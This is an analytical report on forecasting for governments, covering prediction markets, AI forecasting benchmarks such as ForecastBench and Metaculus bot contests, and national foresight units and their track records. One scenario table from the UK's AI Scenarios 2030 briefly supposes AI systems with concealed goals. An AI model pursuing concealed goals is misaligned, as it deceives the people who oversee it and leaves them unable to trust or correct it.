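Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market...*, reanalysed the data and drew attention to the readers' personal forecasts, which the original paper had not compared with the market. He used Brier scores:

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Market | 0.188 |
| Readers' own view before reading | 0.194 |
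| Probability readers took from the report | 0.252 |
| Readers' own view after reading | 0.150 |

Five people working alone matched the market before they read the reports and may have beaten it afterwards, though that difference could be chance. The result therefore gives little support to the idea that the market won through the wisdom of crowds. Mandel also found a correlation of 0.52 between what readers believed and what they thought a report implied. He suspected that they had relied on their own opinions, in which case the test provided little information about the reports.

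The original researchers answered that some correlation between readers' estimates and their own opinions is inevitable, because both concern the same event. Two people who read the same weather forecast for a year, for example, will both expect a warm July. A fairer test is whether readers' estimates match their own opinions more closely than other people's. The average correlation was 0.43 with their own opinions and 0.26 with other people's. The difference between the squares of these figures suggests that personal opinion explained about 12% of the variation in the estimates. The researchers added that they had claimed to measure only what readers understood, not what the authors meant.

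This answer is good enough for deciding what to send a minister, who will also read the report with opinions of their own. In 22 of the 83 questions that more than one reader answered, their estimates of the probability that the same report implied differed by at least 50 percentage points. A report that experienced analysts read so differently has failed to communicate its forecast, but the study cannot show that its authors were poor forecasters. Mandel proposed a better test, in which analysts working in the usual way and traders on the market would answer the same questions, with some of the analysts giving numerical probabilities from the start.

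Neither side emphasized how poorly both the reports and the market did. Stastny and Lehner's calibration figures imply that only 18 of the 99 events happened. The reports seemed to give 24 events a probability between 60% and 80%, but only 8 of those happened. The market did no better in that range, where 4 of 15 events happened. Giving every event an 18% chance would have produced a Brier score of about 0.15, better than the market's 0.188. This comparison is rough, because nobody knew the base rate in advance and Mandel's scores count some questions more than once. Even so, the market's prices were not necessarily accurate enough to act on just because they beat the reports.

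Stastny and Lehner conclude that the analysis of causes in a report can help readers even when its forecast misleads them, and they suggest using crowds to forecast what will happen and reports to explain why. In 37 cases a reader moved away from the probability that a report implied, and in 32 of them the new forecast was more accurate. In one case, a reader who had started at 60% thought the report implied 75% but lowered their forecast to 25%.

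### Later programmes

After ACE, IARPA ran the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, which combined human forecasters with machine models and was still under way when Mandel wrote in 2019. Research outside the programme has since given some support to its central idea, that people and machines make different mistakes. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) tested a simple rule on six existing datasets, two of them on geopolitical forecasting. A person and a machine decide separately, and a second person breaks the tie if they disagree. Across the six datasets, the rule was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote of three people and needed 28% to 44% fewer human decisions.

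The rule works best when the person and the machine are about equally accurate and their errors are not closely related. If the machine is much better, adding the person's opinion makes the result less accurate than the machine's forecast alone. The rule also produces only a yes or no, so an official who needs a probability would have to combine the forecasts in another way.

Britain has a forecasting platform called Cosmic Bazaar. Arc Digital's *Superforecasters in the Cosmic Bazaar* describes civil servants, diplomats, intelligence professionals and academics using it to forecast and debate geopolitical questions anonymously. Anonymity may make it easier for junior officials to disagree with senior ones. The government does not appear to have published the platform's scores or said whether it is still running in 2026.

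The RAND Corporation, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, has a crowd-forecasting programme called the RAND Forecasting Initiative. *Collaborative Intelligence*, a Federation of American Scientists memo for the administration that took office in 2025, names it as a possible host for a new official pilot. The memo urges the intelligence agencies to "resume" their work on crowd forecasting, which suggests that this work had largely lapsed by then. RAND's forecasters and Britain's officials answer different questions from those asked in ACE, so even published scores would not show which programme worked best.

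### Short deadlines and convenient questions

ACE's questions stayed open for an average of 102 days, and none in the first two years lasted much more than a year. The results are not direct evidence about forecasts for 2045, or even for the end of a parliament. The table of Brier scores shows that accuracy improved steadily as deadlines approached, so it would be surprising if forecasts made several years ahead were as accurate.

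The agencies also needed questions that someone could settle quickly and without argument. The Federation of American Scientists complains that this made the questions less relevant to policy. One question from September 2011 asked whether government forces would be involved in a lethal confrontation in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at about 20%, the base rate, and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman, caught fishing illegally in South Korean waters, killed a coast guard officer with a piece of broken glass.

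The event counted as a lethal confrontation at sea under the question's wording. Trained teams did poorly on the question, scoring 0.72, worse than untrained people working alone, who scored about 0.66. But a minister who asked about lethal confrontations at sea would probably have wanted to know the risk of a clash between navies, and the forecasters had been right to give that a low probability. Precise wording makes it possible to score a forecast, but it can also change what the forecast is about.

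IARPA judged the teams on accuracy, not usefulness. A team could win with forecasts that no official had asked for or that arrived too late to affect a decision. Few intelligence reports cited the classified market. The Federation of American Scientists wants officials from bodies such as the National Security Council to help write the questions, and it wants regular reviews of how forecasts influenced decisions. Many of the officials' questions would probably need conditional forecasts, which are harder to score because nobody sees what would have happened under the policy the government didn't choose.

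## How well AI systems forecast in live tests

Researchers now compare AI systems with superforecasters. The fairest comparison is a live test, which uses questions about events that have not happened yet, so nobody can look up the answers. The evidence that AI forecasters now roughly match the best human forecasters comes mainly from two such tests.

### From a question to a probability

A language model without search tools has only its training to draw on when forecasting, for example, whether a foreign government will fall before 30 June, and that training helps little. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six such models on 3,000 old questions from the betting site Polymarket. On questions that closed after mid-2025, the four Claude models had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192, where lower is better. Forecasting the base rate for every question would have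 scored about 0.216. Newer versions of Claude did no better than older ones.

An AI forecaster adds several more steps around the model, starting with breaking the question into parts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the system from the company Cassi AI writes its own sub-questions and search queries. For the official's question, these might cover the date of the next confidence vote, the size of the government's majority and how often similar governments have fallen. The system then retrieves news and discards whatever is old or irrelevant.

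Next, several runs of a model make separate forecasts. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the investment firm Bridgewater in which each run does its own research, choosing each search based on what the last one found. The runs often disagree because one misses a key report or another relies on the wrong base rate. A plain average removes much of this noise and is hard to beat. When the researchers asked a further model to read all the forecasts and choose a final figure, it did worse than the average because it gave too much weight to outliers. They got better results by having that model find the points on which the runs disagreed and search for facts to settle them. For example, if two runs had different figures for the government's majority, it would look up the number of seats.

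The last step corrects for language models' tendency to hedge. They often give a probability of something like 60% for an event with a true chance of 85%. Bridgewater's system uses Platt scaling, which multiplies the logarithm of the odds by one constant and adds another. If the added constant is zero, this is the formula Mandel and Barnes applied to the forecasts of Canada's cautious analysts.

These extra steps used to make little difference. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs simple bots that search the news once, answer a 30-line prompt five times and combine the answers. The best of these came second out of 96 bots in Metaculus's tournament in the second quarter of 2025, but 18th out of 173 in spring 2026. Elaborate systems now have a clear advantage, but large companies aren't the only ones that can build them. Hobbyists built seven of that season's top ten.

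### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which puts 500 yes-or-no questions to AI systems every two weeks. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger describe the two types of question in *How well can large language models predict the future?* Half are dataset questions, which software generates from published data. One from September 2025 was whether the Philippines would have more riots over a 30-day period than its average for the previous year. The other half are market questions from prediction platforms, such as whether fighting between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 casualties among uniformed personnel by the end of that month. The institute considers market questions the better test of human-like judgement, because many concern one-off events that have no data series.

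A group of 39 superforecasters made one set of forecasts in July 2024, and AI systems have answered new questions ever since. The institute therefore adjusts each Brier score for the difficulty of the question. For market questions, it subtracts the Brier score of the market price, so a forecaster who matches the market gets zero. For dataset questions, it estimates difficulty statistically from how different forecasters did.

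In October 2025, superforecasters led the best model, GPT-4.5, with a score of 0.081 against 0.101 (lower is better), and the trend pointed to parity in November 2026. In July 2026, the institute reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's p-value was 0.41, meaning that if the two were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large 41% of the time. The p-values for the other companies' systems were between 0.14 and 0.16. A modest human lead could also produce these figures, so they do not prove equality. Cassi's system was also the first to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

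The institute cautioned that its comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation from 2024, which gets less reliable every year. It promised a new round with superforecasters in autumn 2026, but does not appear to have published results by early December.

### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment, an interested party, disputes the July result. It argues first, in *Not So Fast*, that the institute compared constantly improving AI systems with human performance measured two years earlier. Superforecasters may well have improved since then, if only because they now use AI for research.

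The snapshot also produces confusing numbers. On the Brier Index for market questions, the superforecasters' score fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although nobody had changed a forecast. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, traced the fall to how the institute calculates the index. It adds the average difficulty of all the questions back to each forecaster's adjusted score, so everyone's index falls when newer questions are harder. Anyone who compared the April score for humans with the August score for a machine would wrongly conclude that the machine was far behind.

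Good Judgment's second objection is that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. Teamwork had improved accuracy in IARPA's tournament. But the benchmark uses the median of the 39 forecasts, which captures much of the benefit of having many forecasters, though not of discussion among them. The AI systems also get only one attempt at each market question. Both features make the comparison fairer than Good Judgment suggests, but it still doesn't test superforecasters working as they usually do.

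The third objection is that some of the test questions have little bearing on government decisions. Good Judgment takes its topics from decision makers, whereas ForecastBench's market questions have included whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup. Alur and colleagues, who build AI forecasters, make a similar complaint about chess ratings on ForecastBench and podcast rankings on Metaculus. ForecastBench also includes questions a foreign ministry would care about, such as the one about India and Pakistan. But the July results do not score these questions separately, so an official cannot tell whether AI systems do as well on them as on football.

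Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that some superforecasters also worry about how many systems enter. With so many, one said, "eventually one will fall under this mark by chance". That is a good reason to distrust the exact rank of the top system, but a weaker reason to doubt the July result as a whole, because three companies' systems got close to the superforecasters at once.

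Good Judgment considered Metaculus's approach better because Metaculus has professional forecasters compete against AI systems on current questions. In July 2026, Good Judgment said the professionals had so far won every contest by a large margin.

### Professionals against bots

Metaculus's tournament design avoids the first two objections. In its spring 2026 tournament, which ran from January to April, ten professional forecasters and the bots answered the same 99 questions. The professionals had three days for each question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots had the last 90 minutes of that period and could not see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus combined the ten professionals into one team and ten bots into another. It chose the bots that had done best on the tournament's other questions, so a bot could not get onto the team through luck on the shared questions.

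The score is 100 × ln(b/p), where b and p are the probabilities that the bots and the professionals gave to what actually happened. If the professionals gave 70% to an event that happened and the bots gave 63%, the bots would score 100 × ln(0.63/0.70), or about −10.5. The last column of the table uses the same formula to convert each season's average score back into a probability.

| Season | Bots' average score | Clear win for professionals? | Bots' equivalent when professionals say 70% |
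|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes | 63% |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No | 64% |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes | 59% |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | Yes | 57% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No | 69% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No | 69.8% |

Wilson gives a p-value of 0.935 for the summer gap, so chance could easily produce a gap that size between two equal teams. The further narrowing since spring could also be chance. The large change happened between mid-2025 and early 2026, when Metaculus did not run this comparison.

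In the summer, four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot, down from nine of the ten in spring. A team's score also depends heavily on which bots are in it, and a team of all 274 scored −12.08. A department that bought several cheap systems and averaged their forecasts without checking their records could easily do worse than if it used one good system.

These contests are small. In spring, the plausible range for the bots' true score ran from −4.87 to 2.37, which is consistent with a real but modest human lead. Metaculus found that the professionals had the better forecast on 64% of the questions, but the bots won by larger margins when they won. The bots did worse on yes-or-no questions and better on numerical ones, such as the average US petrol price in April, but only 27 questions were numerical.

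Bots also compete openly with people in the Metaculus Cup, where they held five of the top ten places in August 2026. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, the forecaster de Neufville (2026) likens these results to exhibition matches, although he works with Preseen, a company whose bot came third in the spring cup. A year earlier he thought the best models could not compete with the best people, but he changed his mind, partly because a machine can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. He still finds that AI forecasters are sometimes too confident and cannot open some web pages.

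### Do the systems copy market prices?

In ForecastBench's main contest, AI systems get each market question with the market's price from about ten days before the deadline. Since market prices are usually accurate, a system could score well by repeating them. GPT-4.5 did almost that. Bastani and colleagues found a correlation of 0.994 between its forecasts and the prices, and it submitted the price unchanged on 26 of 122 questions. Good Judgment complains that nobody has shown whether the current leaders do the same.

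Dominus tested whether AI systems could have earned their scores by copying market prices, using data up to 11 August 2026. A system that copied every price it saw would score 70.93 on the Brier Index, and one that looked up the newer price on the day of the deadline would score 72.26. Cassi's system scored about 76.6 and the superforecasters 75.6, so copying alone cannot explain either result. Copying may explain many of the other results, since three-quarters of the systems on the leaderboard scored no better than a system that copied the older price.

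It is less certain whether anyone beats the market. Dominus compared 527 entries with the price on the day of the deadline and found 442 significantly worse. None was significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Without that correction, Cassi's system and the superforecasters were each significantly better than the market. Dominus thinks it fair to skip the correction for these two because others had already singled them out. This reasoning is sound for the superforecasters, who were in the benchmark from the start, but weaker for Cassi, which the institute had singled out because it was already near the top of the same leaderboard.

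The superforecasters also saw the market prices, and one wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." Barring forecasters from seeing prices would therefore have changed the human scores too.

Models without market prices or search tools forecast very badly. ForecastBench's own simple models scored 51.5 without the market price, hardly better than coin-flip guessing, and 68.1 with it, though they would have scored higher still by copying the price exactly. This matters to governments because most questions a ministry faces have no market. The Metaculus contest is somewhat more reassuring because its bots could not see the professionals' forecasts, though they could search for prices elsewhere.

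Good Judgment's best evidence that AI forecasters rely on markets is a *Financial Times* comparison of an AI system, the market and superforecasters on the US Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions since November 2024. By Good Judgment's account, the AI only matched the market, and according to its explanation for April 2026, it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". Superforecasters beat the market. Before the September 2025 rate cut, they put the chance of a cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI had dipped below 90%.

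Good Judgment argues that a system anchored to market prices will follow the market when it overreacts. Its example is the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023, when traders moved towards the view that rate rises were over and superforecasters, correctly, barely changed their forecasts. The argument is sound, but the evidence is limited. The Fed meets only eight times a year, so the comparison covers little more than a dozen decisions. On the September cut, a market price of 92% would have given a Brier score of 0.0064, only slightly worse than the superforecasters' 0. Rate decisions are also among the most heavily traded questions in the world, which leaves any forecaster little room to improve on the price.

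### Why tests on past questions mislead

The *Financial Times* comparison was a backtest, in which an AI system forecasts past events as if they had not yet happened. Backtests are quick because nobody has to wait for the outcomes, but the answers can leak into the forecasts. The model's training data may contain them, as when a model trained in 2025 is asked to forecast the American presidential election of 2024. Search tools can also return articles published after the supposed date of the forecast, which Alur and colleagues found surprisingly hard to prevent. They built a separate process to detect such leaks and checked their results on live markets.

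AI forecasting results can be much better in backtests than in live tests. A 2025 paper reported that Bridgewater's system equalled superforecasters on past ForecastBench questions. In the same year, professional forecasters on Metaculus were beating the bots by their widest margins. This contrast does not prove that answers leaked into the backtest, because the systems and questions differed, but it is a good reason to wait for live scores.

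Leaked answers may distort tests most on the events that ministers care about. Li and colleagues found that models did no better overall on older questions, whose outcomes they could have seen in training. But heavily traded questions were harder for the models than obscure ones only among the newer questions, probably because models remember the outcomes of famous events. A company that shows a minister how well its system would have predicted past crises is therefore offering weak evidence, even if it has taken care to hide the answers.

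### Combining machines with other forecasts

A language model that is less accurate than an existing forecast can still improve it when the two are combined. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, tested four open models without search tools on 4,974 past questions that already had forecasts from markets, crowds or statistical models. The best model's Brier score was about 25% worse than that of the existing forecasts. Yet a weighted combination of model and existing forecasts was 3.35% better than the existing forecasts alone.

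In the simplest version, with one model, the combined forecast is

h = g + λ(f − g)

where g is the existing forecast, f is the model's and λ is the weight on their disagreement. If a market says 70%, a model says 55% and λ is 0.2, the combined forecast is 67%. The best value of λ depends on past errors:

λ = −E[(f − g)(g − y)] / E[(f − g)²]

Here y is the outcome, 1 or 0, and E is the average over past questions. The weight is positive if the model's forecast tends to be lower than the existing forecast when the existing one is too high, and higher when it is too low. If the differences between the two forecasts are unrelated to the existing forecast's errors, then even a model whose reasoning looks good adds nothing, and the best weight is zero.

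The models helped more where fewer people had traded or forecast, so a department would probably gain most on obscure questions that no busy market covers. The gain roughly halved when the model saw the existing forecast first, so an agency that wants a useful second opinion should get the model's forecast before showing it the analyst's. The analyst should probably also commit to a number before seeing the model's, though Tiwari and colleagues did not test people in this way.

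Alur and colleagues found a similar benefit with a stronger system. On 1,610 questions from a busy prediction market, Bridgewater's AI forecaster was slightly less accurate than the market, but combining the two was more accurate than the market alone. Neither study used intelligence analysts, and both relied mainly on backtests. Good Judgment keeps people involved in all its client work and says that AI alone has not matched its superforecasters there, though it admits that the sample is small. As machines improve, the person's contribution could also start to reduce accuracy, as Berger and colleagues found when one partner was much better than the other.

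### Forecasts of AI progress

The most consistent error of both human and AI forecasters has been to underestimate progress in AI itself. In summer 2026, according to Alexander, top forecasters of both kinds gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, by the end of the year. AI solved one by November. A single miss like this is weak evidence of bias, because events with a 5% chance should happen one time in 20. But Alexander reports that forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, though some of the experts he consulted do not think there is a problem with their methods.

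Forecasters also underestimated how quickly AI systems would improve at forecasting. In a survey from February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI systems to beat the human benchmark on ForecastBench by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. Five months later, several systems had matched the benchmark, and one was ahead of it on market questions.

Part of the cause may be advice that makes forecasters accurate on other subjects. The standard Metaculus prompt includes a reminder to the model that good forecasters lean towards the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. That is good advice for questions about governments and borders but not for questions about a technology that has been changing quickly. Specialist knowledge may not be enough to correct the problem. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy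 in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 38 forecasts that superforecasters and subject experts made in 2022 on topics including AI, and found the two groups about equally accurate overall. A minister planning AI policy should be more suspicious of a low probability for some new AI capability than of a low probability for a coup.

### Which ministerial questions the tests cover

The live tests cover only some of the questions that a minister might put to an AI adviser.

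| A minister's question | Coverage in live tests |
|---|---|
| Will a defined public event, such as an election win or a border clash, happen in the next few months? | Good. Both tests consist largely of such questions, though many are on trivial subjects |
| Will a published statistic be higher by a set date? | Good. Half of ForecastBench is of this kind, and it suits machines best |
| What will petrol cost in April? | Some. Bots did well, on few questions |
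| Will this happen within ten years? | Very little. Most long-range questions are still open |
| How soon will AI be able to do a given job? | Some, and forecasts have been too low |
| What will happen if we adopt this policy? | None in these contests, and AI systems did worse on conditional questions in a separate test |
| What do our secret reports imply? | None. The questions and the research are public |
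| What should we be asking about? | None. The organisers supply every question |

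## What national foresight units produce and what evaluations of them found

Many governments give their foresight units the job of working out what the government should be asking about, which the live tests don't cover. Researchers have judged these units by asking officials and experts whether the work influenced policy and, in a few cases, by going back decades later to see what came true.

### Four units and whom they answer to

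Singapore's Centre for Strategic Futures, founded in 2009, is part of the Prime Minister's Office, so it is close to the people who set national priorities. It works on scenarios for the whole government and teaches foresight methods to officials from other ministries.

Once in each parliamentary term, Finland's government submits a report on the future to parliament, where a standing Committee for the Future, made up of MPs, examines it and replies. Ministers therefore have to publicly endorse a long-term view and hear the opposition's response, though neither side has to change a policy afterwards.

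Policy Horizons Canada is a civil service unit that has answered to a committee of deputy ministers, the most senior officials in federal departments. In 2024 it ranked 35 possible disruptions by likelihood and impact. This is closer to forecasting than most foresight work, but one of the top-ranked disruptions was that people cannot tell what is true, and two people scoring it could easily disagree about whether it had happened.

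Britain's Government Office for Science works for the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, Angela McLean. It publishes scenarios and a toolkit of methods and offers to help departments use them, but it can only encourage departments to do so.

### How Britain built its AI scenarios

The Government Office for Science published its most recent exercise, *AI Scenarios 2030*, in June 2026. The method dates from 2023, when the office drew on more than 70 experts to pick five critical uncertainties. These are important factors that are hard to predict, such as how capable AI will become and how far countries will cooperate over it. The team wrote two extreme outcomes for 2030 for each factor, which gave 32 possible combinations. It discarded those that made no sense, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five they found most varied and informative. For the 2026 edition, the office added job losses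 as a sixth uncertainty and rewrote the scenarios.

| Scenario | AI capability by 2030 | Other features |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Better than people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Limited use, few job losses |
| Open Frontier | Better than people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Freely available models nearly match the best, and criminals exploit them |
| Augmented Growth | Equal to most people at most cognitive tasks | People stay involved in most work, and the economy booms |
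| Transformation Economy | Equal to most people at most cognitive tasks | Many office workers lose their jobs, and profits go abroad |
| Take-Off | Better than experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | An arms race, and AI systems with concealed goals |

The scenarios assume no action by the British government, so that a department can add its own policy and work out what would happen, which the office calls stress testing. For example, a department might plan to cut a third of its benefits caseworkers by 2030 because it expects AI to process the claims. In Slow Burn, AI systems still sometimes need people to step in and the law limits what they may do alone, so the department would be short of staff. In Take-Off, the systems could do the work, but unemployment would be above recession levels and claims would rise sharply. The department might therefore make the cuts in reversible stages.

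The office also recommends backcasting, in which a team chooses the future it wants and works backwards to the steps that would lead there. A third exercise adds a shock to a scenario, such as the failure of a safety policy that everyone expected to work.

The office gave no likelihoods, but people who use its scenarios can hardly avoid judging how likely each one is. When the Department of Health and Social Care adapted the scenarios, it assumed high AI capability and kept only the three in which progress continues or speeds up. In effect, it judged a slowdown unlikely enough to ignore. That may be right, but nobody had to state or defend a probability, and the exercise could not show whether a health plan would fail if AI turned out less capable than assumed.

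The office's key findings include predictions, although it calls its scenarios "not predictions". One is that AI is expected to become the main source of growth in British productivity. Statisticians could check this if the office added a date and a definition.

Scenarios without probabilities can still be shown wrong, because events may fall outside the range they cover. At the lowest point on the office's capability scale, AI in 2030 supports scientific discoveries but cannot drive breakthroughs by itself. By November, five months after publication, AI had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems. People were involved, so this does not strictly refute the slow scenarios, but they already look too slow. The first edition, the *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, had a similar problem. The office wrote it in 2023 and published it in April 2025, by which time AI had changed a great deal.

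### Evidence that ministers use the work

The Government Office for Science says departments have used the first set of scenarios widely and regularly ask for them, but it does not list any decisions that changed as a result. Its fullest example, the health department's exercise, ends with officials using interviews with clinicians, regulators and others to improve the scenarios.

In 2021 the School of International Futures, a non-profit that also sells foresight training and advice, compared several national foresight systems for the British government. It associated effective foresight with support from senior leaders, trained staff across departments and regular links to policymaking. Singapore and Finland have much of this. But when the OECD reviewed Finland's system in 2022, it found a gap between the foresight the government produced and its use in decisions, despite the country's parliamentary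 committee and regular report.

These reviews rely on interviews, workshops and case studies. They tend to start with countries already known for foresight and often interview people who work in the field. Even if units with senior support have more influence, the support may not be the cause. A prime minister who already cares about the long term is more likely both to back a foresight unit and to listen to it.

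The evidence from Japan has a similar weakness. Yoda (2010), in *Perceptions of Domain Experts on Impact of Foresight on Policy-Making*, asked experts who had taken part in five Japanese exercises between 1996 and 2007 how the exercises had affected policy. The experts knew the exercises well, but they were not the ministers who would have had to act, and having given their time, they had reason to think the work mattered. Cuhls (2016) writes that foresight has accompanied policymaking in Japan for 50 years, which is a weaker claim than saying it has changed policy.

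None of these studies compared a department's plan before an exercise with its plan afterwards. An evaluation that did so would be stronger, and ideally it would also track a similar department that did not take part.

### The closure of the Global Trends unit

A unit that depends on senior leaders' support can also lose it. The Strategic Futures Group wrote Global Trends, a public report on the world 15 to 20 years ahead that American intelligence agencies had produced every four or five years since 1997. On 20 August 2025 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence announced a reorganisation under its director, Tulsi Gabbard, that abolished the group.

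In its *Fact Sheet* on the changes, ODNI accused the group of neglecting its purpose and pushing a partisan agenda. Gabbard's team had reviewed a draft of the 2025 edition and concluded that it broke professional standards and "ran counter to all of the current President's national security priorities". Poor standards would be a good reason to reject a draft, but outsiders cannot judge that accusation because ODNI scrapped the report. Conflict with the president's priorities is a bad reason, because a long-range report is most useful to a president when it raises problems that current policy ignores.

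Former officials told the *New York Times* that the Global Trends report's warnings on climate change had become an obstacle to the administration's support for fossil fuels, according to Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent*. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, denied that the report ever had a political agenda.

ODNI does not appear to have published another edition or created a replacement. The series would be hard for a future administration to revive, because staff under the outgoing president spent months preparing each edition so that it could appear soon after the new president took office. The agencies' main public report, ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), now looks much less far ahead, concentrating on threats during the next year. Gabbard also directed IARPA,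 which had funded the ACE forecasting tournament, to prioritize near-term problems over long-term concepts.

The group could not point to a record of accuracy in its defence. The essay *How Tulsi Gabbard Is Censoring the Future* credits earlier editions with identifying the possibility of global pandemics and greater international migration. But a report that raises dozens of possibilities over 20 years will usually include some that happen. To judge whether its writers had unusual foresight, someone would also have to count the possibilities that did not happen.

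Even definite long-range statements can be hard to score. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* quotes a 1980 forecast that the world's population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000. The actual figure was about 6.1 billion. Because the forecast gave no margin of error, it could be judged either wrong or impressively close.

### Japan's surveys, checked decades later

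Japan has surveyed experts about future technology every five years since 1971 and has gone back to check the results. It uses the Delphi method, in which experts answer a questionnaire, see a summary of everyone's answers and answer again. Many move towards the majority the second time. For each topic, such as an HIV vaccine, the organisers publish the median year in which the experts expect it to arrive.

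Yokoo (2011), in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*, reports on the first five surveys, which ran from 1971 to 1992. Expert panels found that about 70% of the topics had come true at least in part. The panels did not compare the expected year with the actual one, because it was often hard to say exactly when something had arrived, so a technology expected in 1985 that appeared in 2005 counted as a success. The result is therefore much less impressive than a 70% success rate for forecasts with deadlines.

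The Institute for Future Engineering's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011) gives a fairer comparison because it uses the status of each survey's forecasts about 20 years later.

| Survey | Year of check | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (1971) | 1989 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| Second (1977) | 1994 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| Third (1982) | 1999 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
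| Fourth (1987) | 2004 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| Fifth (1992) | 2009 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

The fall from 28% to 10% does not show that experts got worse. In the first survey, experts expected 24% of the topics to be realised soon, compared with 2% in the fifth. Later surveys also asked more often about the widespread use of a technology, which depends on social conditions and is hard to declare complete. Most of the successes were partial, and the panels counted a topic as partly realised if it had come true from some points of view but not from others.

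A later check covered 1,596 topics, mostly from the sixth and seventh surveys, using a search for published evidence, a questionnaire and expert panels. According to the Institute for Future Engineering's *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2023), it again found about 70% at least partly realised. The experts had chosen topics they thought worth pursuing, and nobody asked a comparison group of laypeople which ones would succeed, so the figure cannot show how much the experts' knowledge helped them predict.

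The individual failures are more informative. In the sixth survey, experts expected scientists to clone livestock from ordinary body cells by 2015. Scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in February 1997, just after the experts had answered. Yokoo blames the use of a median, which hides the few people who see a breakthrough coming. An AI forecaster that averages many runs could hide a correct outlier in the same way. Experts were too optimistic about preventing cancer from spreading within the body, and every survey postponed the expected date.

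Some topics went unrealised because something better replaced them. The fifth survey forecast an international network of digital telephone lines by 2004, but other technology made it unnecessary. Experts gave this kind of reason for about 30% of the unrealised topics in the fourth and fifth surveys. The forecast was a correct sign that people would want to send data around the world, but a minister who had funded that particular network would have wasted the money.

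### Forecasts scored after 25 years

Japan's experts gave dates without probabilities, so their forecasts have no Brier score. The best long-range scores come from Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked a total of 47 forecasters how likely various countries were to become declared nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast changes to national borders, including successful secessions. The last outcomes became known in 2022.

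The researchers chose slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a fair chance, and left out countries such as Iceland that would have made the task too easy. They compared specialists in each subject with other forecasters, and compared both groups with someone who always gave the base rate. The base-rate comparison is demanding because nobody could have known the base rate for the next 25 years in advance. The table gives Brier scores.

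| Subject | Years ahead | Base rate | Non-specialists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons | 10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons | 25 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders | 5 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders | 10 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders | 25 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Forecasts about both borders and nuclear weapons became less accurate the further ahead they looked, and error grew 2.5 times as fast for borders. Part of the decline reflects harder questions rather than less skill, because more events happen over a longer period. Borders changed in 10% of cases within five years and in 23% within 25. Comparing the forecasters with the base rate adjusts for this. At 5 and 10 years, the border forecasters' scores were about a third better than the base rate's, but at 25 years they were only about an eighth better. The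 nuclear specialists' error was still half the base rate's at 25 years.

So there is no single time horizon beyond which forecasting becomes useless. But the evidence for long-range skill is limited. Only three countries, India, Pakistan and North Korea, became declared nuclear powers, and the study included just 15 nuclear specialists across the two years. The forecasters spent about a minute on each country. Tetlock and colleagues attribute whatever predictability they found to easy questions and a calm period of history.

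The forecasters also handled time badly. If the risk of an event is *f* in each period and the periods are independent, the chance of at least one event in *T* periods is

P = 1 − (1 − f)^T

A constant 10% risk every five years adds up to about 41% over 25 years, because 1 − 0.9⁵ is about 0.41. Most people whose starting estimate was 10% or more raised it too little for longer periods. Nuclear specialists came closest to the formula. The risk may not be constant, but an official who is given 10% for five years and 12% for 25 should ask why the forecaster expects the danger to fade.

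The forecasts were also too coarse for low risks. Forecasters could choose only multiples of 10% and were told to round down to zero if they thought the risk was closer to zero than to 10%. As a result, 65% of their answers were zero. This rounding does little harm to a Brier score, but a minister cannot prepare sensibly for a nuclear danger if a forecast of zero might mean 4%.

Forecasts about nuclear war show how much a good record can depend on luck. In 1997, nuclear specialists put the chance of nuclear weapons being used in combat within ten years at 5% on average, while other forecasters put it at 13%. No nuclear weapons were used in combat, so the specialists scored better. If they had been used, the same forecasts would have given the specialists the worse scores. Forecasters' track records on past events give little help in choosing whom to believe about an event that hasn't happened.

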